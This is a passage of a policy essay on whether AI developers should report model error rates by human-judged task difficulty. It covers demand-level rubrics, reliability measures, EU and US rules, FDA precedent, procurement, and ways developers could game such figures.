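ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes each item by what it demands of whoever attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) present it in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Several of them also worked on the 2024 study of 32 models. Their 18 rubrics cover 11 general abilities (such as logical reasoning), five areas of knowledge, how unusual the task is, and how long it takes. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three sample items per level. A nineteenth label records how hard it is to guess the answer.

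Because its levels refer to people's abilities, ADeLe is closely related to human-judged difficulty, but it separates the reasons an item is difficult. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues leave it to future work to check these proportions properly.

Separating the reasons a question is difficult can explain results that a single difficulty rating can't. For example, a small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH, a mathematics test, and 59.1% on GPQA. According to the rubrics, GPQA demands less reasoning but more scientific knowledge. A buyer who can give the model reference documents might therefore expect them to help more on questions like GPQA's than on the mathematics.

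ADeLe also gives each model an ability score on every rubric. The score is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success on items that demand no more than that level on any other rubric. It should change little when the test's mix of items changes. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on about 3,800 items used to measure its knowledge of natural science. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. Error rates by difficulty level should also change little when the mix changes.

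To predict success on new items, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the 19 labels. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure:

| Items to predict | Average result |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 |
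| Any items, using only the model's average accuracy | 0.5 |

The rubrics predict success well, but not always much better than other methods. A language model trained to predict success from the question's text did about as well on familiar tasks and scored 0.79 on new ones. The rubrics had a clearer advantage on entirely new benchmarks, which are probably closer to what a buyer faces.

Labeling 1,000 items on all 18 rubrics with only human raters would take five people 900 to 1,800 hours in total, since each person took 30 to 60 minutes to label 50 items on one rubric. A single difficulty rating for each item took 167 hours in the earlier budget. Zhou and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label all 16,108 of their items and checked 50 labels per rubric against a human consensus. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where more than 0.7 counts as good. However, the human raters were all co-authors,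 and this index can be high even when raters can't tell similar items apart.

Some of ADeLe's limits matter a lot for finding errors on easy work. It covers only text, so it would miss the image-reading errors that were most common in Humanity's First Exam. It excluded benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored above 75% to avoid having too many trivial items, but an evaluator needs trivial items to measure rare failures. Its ability score comes from a smooth curve, which can hide a cluster of failures at level 1.

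A developer can't change the labels by choosing which other models to include, although it could choose the labelling model that gives the most flattering results. Anyone with the items could check for this by reapplying the public rubrics.

### Reliability profiles

A model's average also doesn't show whether it would succeed again on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 measures in four groups:

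- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula is symmetrical between successes and failures, so five failures also give 1.

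Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. The first is easier to use safely because staff can learn which tasks not to give it. But an agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so reports need to give the error rate alongside consistency.

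Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found a large difference of this kind in practice. They asked 12 models to extract eight pieces of information about each of 60 medical exam questions, three times each. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 made no errors in the runs they completed, but each failed one run. Gemini 3.5 Flash made no errors in the one run it completed, but failed the other two. With only one run per model, all three could have appeared flawless. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen, and some of the failures came from the companies' web services instead of the models.

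Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, despite large gains in accuracy. Recent models were better at judging their own chances of success but were barely more consistent. A model that is always right is also consistent, so one objection is that this problem will disappear as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues agree about perfect models but argue that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

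On GAIA, which has three difficulty levels, consistency usually changed steadily as tasks got harder, rising for some models and falling for others. Robustness had no systematic relationship with difficulty. A table of accuracy by difficulty therefore can't replace measures of reliability such as these.

These measures need no difficulty ratings, but they require many more runs. Five repeats, five rewordings, one run with faults and one with changed formats would make 12 attempts per task, or 1,980 for GAIA instead of 165. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could optimise the scores without fixing the causes of failure. The overall score is easier to game than the separate measures because it is an average, so good predictability can offset poor consistency.

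### Breakdowns by subject or severity of harm

Reporting accuracy by subject takes little extra work, since many tests already label their items by subject, and readers can easily find their own field. Sometimes it is also more informative than reporting accuracy by difficulty. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, for example, subject mattered more than the question writers' difficulty labels.

But a single subject can combine different kinds of work. The OpenEval group analysed MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and found that the main differences between models seemed to follow the type of reasoning more than the subject. For instance, some items required calculations in several steps, while others mostly required recall. Items within psychology or within physics could differ a lot in this way. The group does not treat these findings as definitive.

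Subject scores are also hard to compare if one subject has harder items. A model might score 90% in law and 70% in medicine only because the medical questions are harder. Reporting accuracy by difficulty within each subject would help, but it requires a large test. Splitting 500 easy items evenly among five subjects leaves 100 in each, and even a perfect score on 100 items is compatible with an error rate of 3%. As with difficulty levels, the developer should define the subject groups before running the test.

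Severity of harm also matters because an easy task can have serious consequences. A misplaced decimal point in a drug dose may be a simple mistake, but it could kill a patient. The raters in the specimen disclosure could answer a second question about how much harm an unnoticed error could do. This would add to the cost. Some harms also depend on the model's answer as well as the task, so someone would have to review the errors too.

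Rabanser and colleagues had a language model judge whether agents broke rules in τ-bench, and how severely. They count a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the average severity and the share of tasks with a violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

This score is 0.975 both for an agent with low-severity violations on 10% of tasks and for one with high-severity violations on 2.5%. Many companies would much prefer the first, so it is better to report the number of violations at each level of severity, as Rabanser and colleagues also do. A lenient judge could still make an agent look safer than it is, so people should check a sample of the judgments.

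### Which could replace difficulty levels?

| What to report | What a reader learns | Main cost | Main way to game it | Human raters? | Could it replace difficulty levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-judged difficulty levels | How often the model fails at work people consider easy | Ratings, about $5,000 for 1,000 short items | Moving the cut-offs | Yes | – |
| Item-level results | Many things, after further analysis | Preparing the data | Training on released items | No | Only if others rate the items |
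| Model-estimated difficulty | Whether the model fails where other models fail | Results from many models | Choosing the other models | No | No |
| Task demands (ADeLe) | Why the model fails, and its chances on new text tasks | Automatic labelling | Choosing the labelling model | For checks | Possibly |
| Reliability | Whether success holds up under repetition and small changes | Many more runs | Optimising the scores | No | No |
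| Subject | Which fields the model is weak in | Little, if labels exist | Choosing the groups | No | No |
| Severity of harm | How serious the failures are | Judging possible and actual harm | Using a lenient judge | Preferably | No |

ADeLe is the strongest candidate because its demand levels are defined in relation to people and it can predict success on unfamiliar tests. An evaluator could use it to build a difficulty table, for example by defining an item as easy if none of its demands is above level 1. The developer would then report the observed error rate on those items next to the ability profile.

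Before such a table could replace direct ratings, ADeLe would need many more easy items, rubrics for images, and evidence that people outside the research team agree with its labels. The evaluator would also have to check that people still find an item easy when it combines several small demands. Until then, direct ratings are a simpler way to find out what nurses or lawyers expect to be easy.

If a developer won't pay for difficulty ratings, its best option is to publish its item-level results together with the items, so that a hospital group or a university can have nurses rate how hard each item is.

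## Whether regulators and buyers would use the figures

No law or official standard in the EU or the United States appears to require accuracy by human-judged difficulty, and there is no good evidence that buyers have asked for it. Developers could still report the figures under several existing rules. The closest fit is the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will require developers to tell customers what could make accuracy vary, starting in December 2027.

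### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts detailed duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Article 15 requires them to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). It doesn't specify which metrics are relevant, so a developer could probably comply by reporting a single average.

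Article 13, which covers the contents of those instructions, is more promising. Developers must state the accuracy that customers can expect, along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. If a developer knows that its system fails on 1% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, the difficulty of a case is arguably one of those circumstances. Article 13 also requires results for specific groups of people where appropriate but, like Mitchell and colleagues' model card, leaves out kinds of task.

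Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a developer must keep for the authorities, including signed test reports, the main characteristics of the test data, overall expected accuracy and accuracy for specific groups. The developer must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system, so an authority could ask why the developer chose an average. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers also urge developers to describe performance without misleading statements (*Recital 74*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A correct average can still mislead a customer with mostly hard tasks, who would have no warning that model A's accuracy on them is far below 90%.

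In May 2026 the EU postponed these duties because the supporting standards weren't ready. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the accuracy rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates.

The standards matter because EU law presumes that a developer who follows them has complied. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, shows slow progress. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard on quality management in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

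There is therefore still time to propose a breakdown by difficulty. But an accuracy standard has to suit systems as different as those used for exam marking and border control, so its drafters are more likely to accept a general duty to report known causes of error than a compulsory table of accuracy by difficulty.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Language models such as GPT and Gemini come under a separate chapter of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. Their developers must document how they tested a model and what they found, and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. For models that pose "systemic risk", Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and of how the developer looks for limitations. The annex doesn't mention difficulty, and the public has no right to see the documents.

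Companies that build products on these models have a right to separate documentation, which must help them understand what the model can and can't do. Annex XII sets out its minimum contents, which include the model's size, licence and types of input but not test results. A hospital software company could therefore receive all the required documentation and still not know how often the model fails at simple tasks.

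The Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real conditions. A breakdown by difficulty could support a claim of external validity when the test's mix of tasks differs from the mix in real use.

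However, that chapter is about severe risks, such as help with building weapons, so an evaluator would mostly want to know the hardest tasks a model can do, and errors on easy tasks would matter less. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and as the European Parliament explains, following the code doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

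The AI Office can ask a developer for additional information it needs to check compliance, so it could probably obtain error rates by difficulty without a new law. It would first need a reason to think those rates are relevant to one of the developer's legal duties.

### NIST's draft and the comments on it

In the United States, the closest thing to the proposal is a suggestion in NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2 to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. Because the suggestion is only to consider reporting item-level results, a developer could follow the draft in full and still publish only averages.

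The draft has other advice that would improve a difficulty table. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that it recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises against generalising beyond what a test was meant to measure. NIST took comments until 31 March and has apparently not published a final version. The International Network was still citing the draft in July, and the recent news list of NIST's AI centre doesn't include a final text. That list also omits the January draft, though, so the final text's absence there isn't conclusive.

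Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers behind the 12 reliability measures, asks NIST to treat reliability as a goal of testing alongside capability. It also asks that evaluators run each task several times and publish item-level results and the variation between runs. It doesn't ask for accuracy by difficulty, and it mentions difficulty only once, when it says that many of the researchers' measures depend on "task difficulty or capability level" and tell readers more than an overall figure.

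Their comment still contains a good argument for a difficulty table. They want evaluators to say whether a result supports automation or only supervised use, since 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the work but too low when nobody does. With the table, a company could decide this separately for each difficulty level. The company might let model A handle easy tasks alone, where its accuracy is 99%, and have staff check the hard ones.

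The other comment, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), comes from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations, most of them civil-rights and consumer groups. The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when they recommend houses. The groups want developers to report performance by race, sex, disability and other legally protected characteristics, with stricter standards for uses such as housing, lending and health care. This is demand for more detail than an average gives, but a difficulty table wouldn't meet it, because a model's overall error rate on easy items doesn't show whether it fails one group far more often than another.

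A second NIST project might suit the proposal better because it is about documents instead of tests. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) outlines a standard that also covers AI models and includes a template. Adding an optional line to a template is much easier than changing a law. The line could be for listing which features of a task affect accuracy, with human-judged difficulty as an example.

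### The international guide

The International Network brings together AI institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's guide in July. Of the official documents, the guide deals with difficulty most directly. It says evaluators should record a test's intended difficulty and consider whether its range of difficulty suits how they will use the results. It also says they should keep full logs, because averages are "insufficient on their own".

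However, this advice is about choosing a test, and the guide does not cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could also choose a test with a good range of difficulty and keep logs of every answer, but publish only one number.

Some of the advice could make errors on easy work harder to find. The International Network warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are useless for comparing models, and tells evaluators of leading models to watch for tests where the top scores have bunched together. This advice helps people who want to rank models, but not a buyer who wants to measure rare failures on routine jobs. The guide also tells evaluators to start from their purpose, so a careful reader might still keep an easy test.

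The guide also recommends using 70% to 80% of a test's items to adjust prompts and settings and the other 20% to 30% for the final result, so that evaluators don't tune a model to the items they report on. But if a test had 1,000 items, half of them easy, this split would leave only 100 to 150 easy items for the table. Even if the model got all of them right, its true error rate could still be as high as 2% or 3%. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that large tests need a smaller share for tuning, so an evaluator who plans a difficulty table should decide how many easy items it needs before splitting the test.

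### Federal testing and state laws

The US government also tests models itself, but few outsiders can see how. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but didn't release the document, the test metrics or a starting date.

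Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. Officials could well sort hacking tasks by the skill a person would need, as the UK institute does, but they would be looking for success on the hardest tasks. Nothing public suggests they want to know about failures on easy ones.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a model, covering such things as its intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law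 requires general accuracy figures or a breakdown by human-judged difficulty, though a developer could include the breakdown in the same report.

The people who enforce these laws would have little use for the invented nursing table. They might use a difficulty breakdown for dangerous tasks, but that would be a different table with different raters.

### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices are a useful precedent because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long received results broken down by type of patient and type of case. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA rules require the labelling to summarise performance by relevant features, such as the characteristics of the lesion, the stage of disease and the imaging equipment. These features are closely related to difficulty, since a small, early tumour is usually harder to spot than a large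 one. FDA guidance also lets developers fill a study with cases that doctors find challenging, a practice it calls stress testing.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often such results change a decision. The FDA doesn't normally publish the applications it turns down, so they can't see whether a weak result for small tumours led to a rejection. The public record for approved devices is also limited. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu, Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. FDA reviewers may have seen more than the public did, but hospitals choosing a device couldn't see that extra information.

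The FDA can act on accuracy figures broken down by group, as it did with pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared the clips' readings with blood tests. Among patients whose clip showed an acceptable level, the blood test found dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. The FDA issued a safety warning within months, and in January 2025 it proposed much larger studies with a wider range of skin tones.

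The FDA's earlier guidance asked for some diversity, but a study could meet it with ten people, two of them with dark skin. Two people are far too few to reveal a difference of eight percentage points. The failure became known only when outside researchers analysed hospital records, and the FDA took more than four years to propose new study requirements. This suggests that a rule for AI models needs a minimum number of easy items, and that regulators may act faster if outsiders have the item-level results.

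Unlike most AI regulators, the FDA also reviews a device for a stated use, so it can narrow that use or demand a warning when the device does badly on some kinds of case. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no official has to decide whether it is good enough for routine nursing questions. A breakdown of accuracy by difficulty is therefore much more likely to affect a decision under the EU's high-risk rules, where a system has an intended purpose, than under its rules for general-purpose models.

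### What public buyers ask for

In a December 2025 memo, M-26-04, the White House budget office told US federal agencies that buy language models to obtain model reports, such as model cards or system cards, along with the vendor's acceptable use policy and guidance for users. The memo implements an order against ideological bias in government AI, so it wasn't written to address reliability on easy tasks. An earlier memo, M-25-22, covers AI purchases more broadly, including how agencies should monitor performance after they sign a contract. Neither memo appears to call for results broken down by difficulty.

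A difficulty table in a system card would reach federal buyers without any new rule, and some government staff might be able to interpret it. NIST's AI centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out models. A central team like this could compare error rates by difficulty once for dozens of agencies. It could also ask vendors for item-level results and have federal employees rate how difficult the items are.

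NIST invited procurement specialists to comment on AI 800-2 and listed "procurers" among the intended readers of its statistical report, AI 800-3. This only shows that NIST thinks buyers should care about such information.

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise departments to assess their data before buying, to involve people with different skills and to avoid systems whose workings they can't examine. Its *AI Playbook* (2025) also covers buying. Many UK public bodies must publish a record for each important algorithmic tool they use, and the template has a space for the model's performance. Error rates by difficulty would fit there but aren't required, and a department could include them only if its supplier had provided them.

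Contracts would give buyers more power than guidance does. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI let the parties set the required accuracy, so a hospital could demand an error rate below 2% on items that nurses rate as easy. No published tender is known to include such a term, and vendors of language models often disclaim any promise of accurate answers in their standard commercial terms.

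### Whether buyers read model reports

The best evidence on this question is indirect. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out evaluation and limitations. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. So documentation may attract users, but people who download a free model aren't typical buyers, and the researchers didn't test which parts of the cards users read.

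Nobody seems to have tested whether a difficulty table helps procurement staff choose better. An experiment wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could describe a company's work to 200 buyers and give them all reports on models A and B, but include the table for only half of the buyers. If the table raised the share who chose the better model from 50% to 70%, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could also reveal misuse, such as buyers treating every task in their own field as easy.

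Many companies will prefer to try a model on their own work, and NIST is encouraging this. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. A trial on real work is more relevant than a published test, because the buyer doesn't have to guess whether the tasks resemble its own. But few companies will check enough easy tasks to measure a low error rate, so a published table would still be useful alongside a trial.

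### What a minimal rule would contain

If a regulator or a large buyer did want the figures, a short rule would be enough. Whenever a developer recommends a model for a particular kind of work and supports this with an average test score, it would also have to publish error rates by human-judged difficulty or explain why it can't. The rule would need four further parts:

- **Raters.** An independent evaluator recruits at least five people who do that work. They rate the items without seeing the answers or any model's results.
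- **Items.** The evaluator draws them at random from a pool that it describes in public, and doesn't select them by whether models failed. At least 300 should be easy, enough for a perfect score to show an error rate below 1%.
- **Withheld data.** The developer doesn't see the items before the test. Afterwards, the evaluator publishes half of them with their ratings and marks, and keeps the other half for later models.
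- **Settings.** The evaluator tests the version that customers get by default, in a run that it has announced in advance.

NIST already runs a programme that tests models on data developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it covers only selected areas. Starting with image-and-text models would suit a difficulty table well, since most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found on easy items came from misreading images. NIST or a similar body would only need to have people rate how difficult the items are.

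Keeping half of the items secret also lets the evaluator check for memorisation. Suppose a test has 500 published easy items and 500 secret ones, and a later model fails 2 of the published items and 15 of the secret ones. If the two halves were equally hard for the model, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The developer has probably trained on the published half, deliberately or not, so the evaluator should report the 3% error rate from the secret half.

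To test a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the evaluator has to send it the secret test items, which the developer could then store. The evaluator therefore needs a contract that forbids this, and should replace some of the items every year.

The developer should pay for the ratings but not choose the evaluator. If it chose the evaluator, evaluators would have a reason to be lenient in order to win the next job.

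### How a developer could game it

Without an independent evaluator, a developer could improve its figures by adding trivial items. Model B failed 40 of 500 easy items, or 8%. If its developer added 500 sums such as 3 + 4 and the model got them all right, the error rate would drop to 4%, and every item would still meet the definition of easy. The report should give the median expected failure rate within each level, as well as the cut-offs, to expose this.

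A developer could also lower its error rate on easy items by its choice of raters. Suppose 100 of model B's easy items are drug-dose calculations, which account for 30 of its 40 easy failures. Nurses rate them as easy, but the public would probably rate them as hard. If the developer used the public's ratings, model B's error rate would fall from 8% to 2.5% (10 of 400) on easy items and rise from 15% to 20% on hard ones. The developer could still truthfully say that people had rated every item. The rule specifies raters who do the work in order to prevent this.

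A developer could also repeat the test and publish the best result. If a model's true error rate on easy items is 2%, it has about a 15% chance of making three errors or fewer on a random set of 300, for a measured error rate of 1% or less. Across ten such sets, the chance of at least one result that good is about 80%. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments before testing starts. That makes selective reporting much harder, provided every run must also be published.

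Cleaning the answer keys can hide errors too. If a developer declares three of the five easy items that model A failed "ambiguous" and removes them, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. Some removals will be justified, so the rule can't forbid them, but the evaluator should publish the removed items and the error rate with those items included.

Training a model to do well in the table isn't gaming if the model also makes fewer mistakes on easy work outside the test, which is what buyers want. NFHA and its allies warn that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers, but new secret items each year would show whether the improvement extends beyond the test.

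The hardest loophole to close is that a developer could avoid the rule by calling its model "general-purpose" and never recommending it for nursing or any other job. A regulator could respond by applying the rule to every test in a model report, but Anthropic's system card alone covers more than 30 tests. At $5,000 for each set of 1,000 short items, rating their difficulty would cost over $150,000, and tests with long tasks would cost far more. A better rule would name a few common kinds of work, such as customer service and bookkeeping, and require every large developer to report results for them.

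### The case for leaving it voluntary

The best argument against a legal requirement is that researchers still don't know how well human-judged difficulty predicts the errors of current models. The evidence differs from test to test, and some expert labels are poor predictors even of how people perform. If a law required the table now, developers who don't care about it would buy the cheapest ratings that comply. A buyer could be worse off with a table based on poor ratings than with an average accuracy figure, because the table looks more precise.

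Laws also change more slowly than AI tests do. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and had stopped relying on it 18 months later. In the EU, nearly three and a half years passed between the first request for AI standards and the publication of the first one. A law that named particular tests or difficulty levels would probably be out of date before it applied. The minimal rule avoids naming tests, but officials would still have to update its list of common jobs.

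The cost would also be harder for small developers to bear. A few thousand dollars is trivial for a company like Google, but a university group that gives its model away might publish no test results rather than pay it. A rule could exempt small developers, as California's law partly does.

According to a well-known argument, competition will lead developers to publish the figures without a law. Suppose developers' error rates on easy items are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, and buyers assume that any developer who doesn't publish has the average rate of 5%. Every developer below 5% then has a reason to publish. The average among the rest is now 7.5%, so those between 5% and 7.5% publish too, and this continues until only the worst are left. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument in 1981.

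Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers know that the figures could exist, can trust them, and treat missing figures as a bad sign. People often don't treat missing information that way. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a laboratory game in which one player could show a number to another or hide it, and found that players weren't suspicious enough of those who hid it. Reuel and colleagues' audit found that AI developers seldom publish even basic test settings, which would cost them almost nothing. Difficulty ratings do cost money, so voluntary disclosure of them is unlikely to become common unless someone asks for it.

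A regulator that wants to require something now could require item-level results instead. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds a reason unrelated to difficulty: such data show which test items are no longer informative, so maintainers can replace only those. Requiring these results would not commit anyone to a particular way of rating items, but it would leave the rating to outsiders.

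A large buyer could also ask for the table in a single tender. The General Services Administration, for instance, could request error rates on easy items for one common task, such as answering questions about benefits, and give credit to vendors who supply them. This would require no legislation and would soon show whether vendors can produce the figures and whether officials consider them when choosing a vendor.
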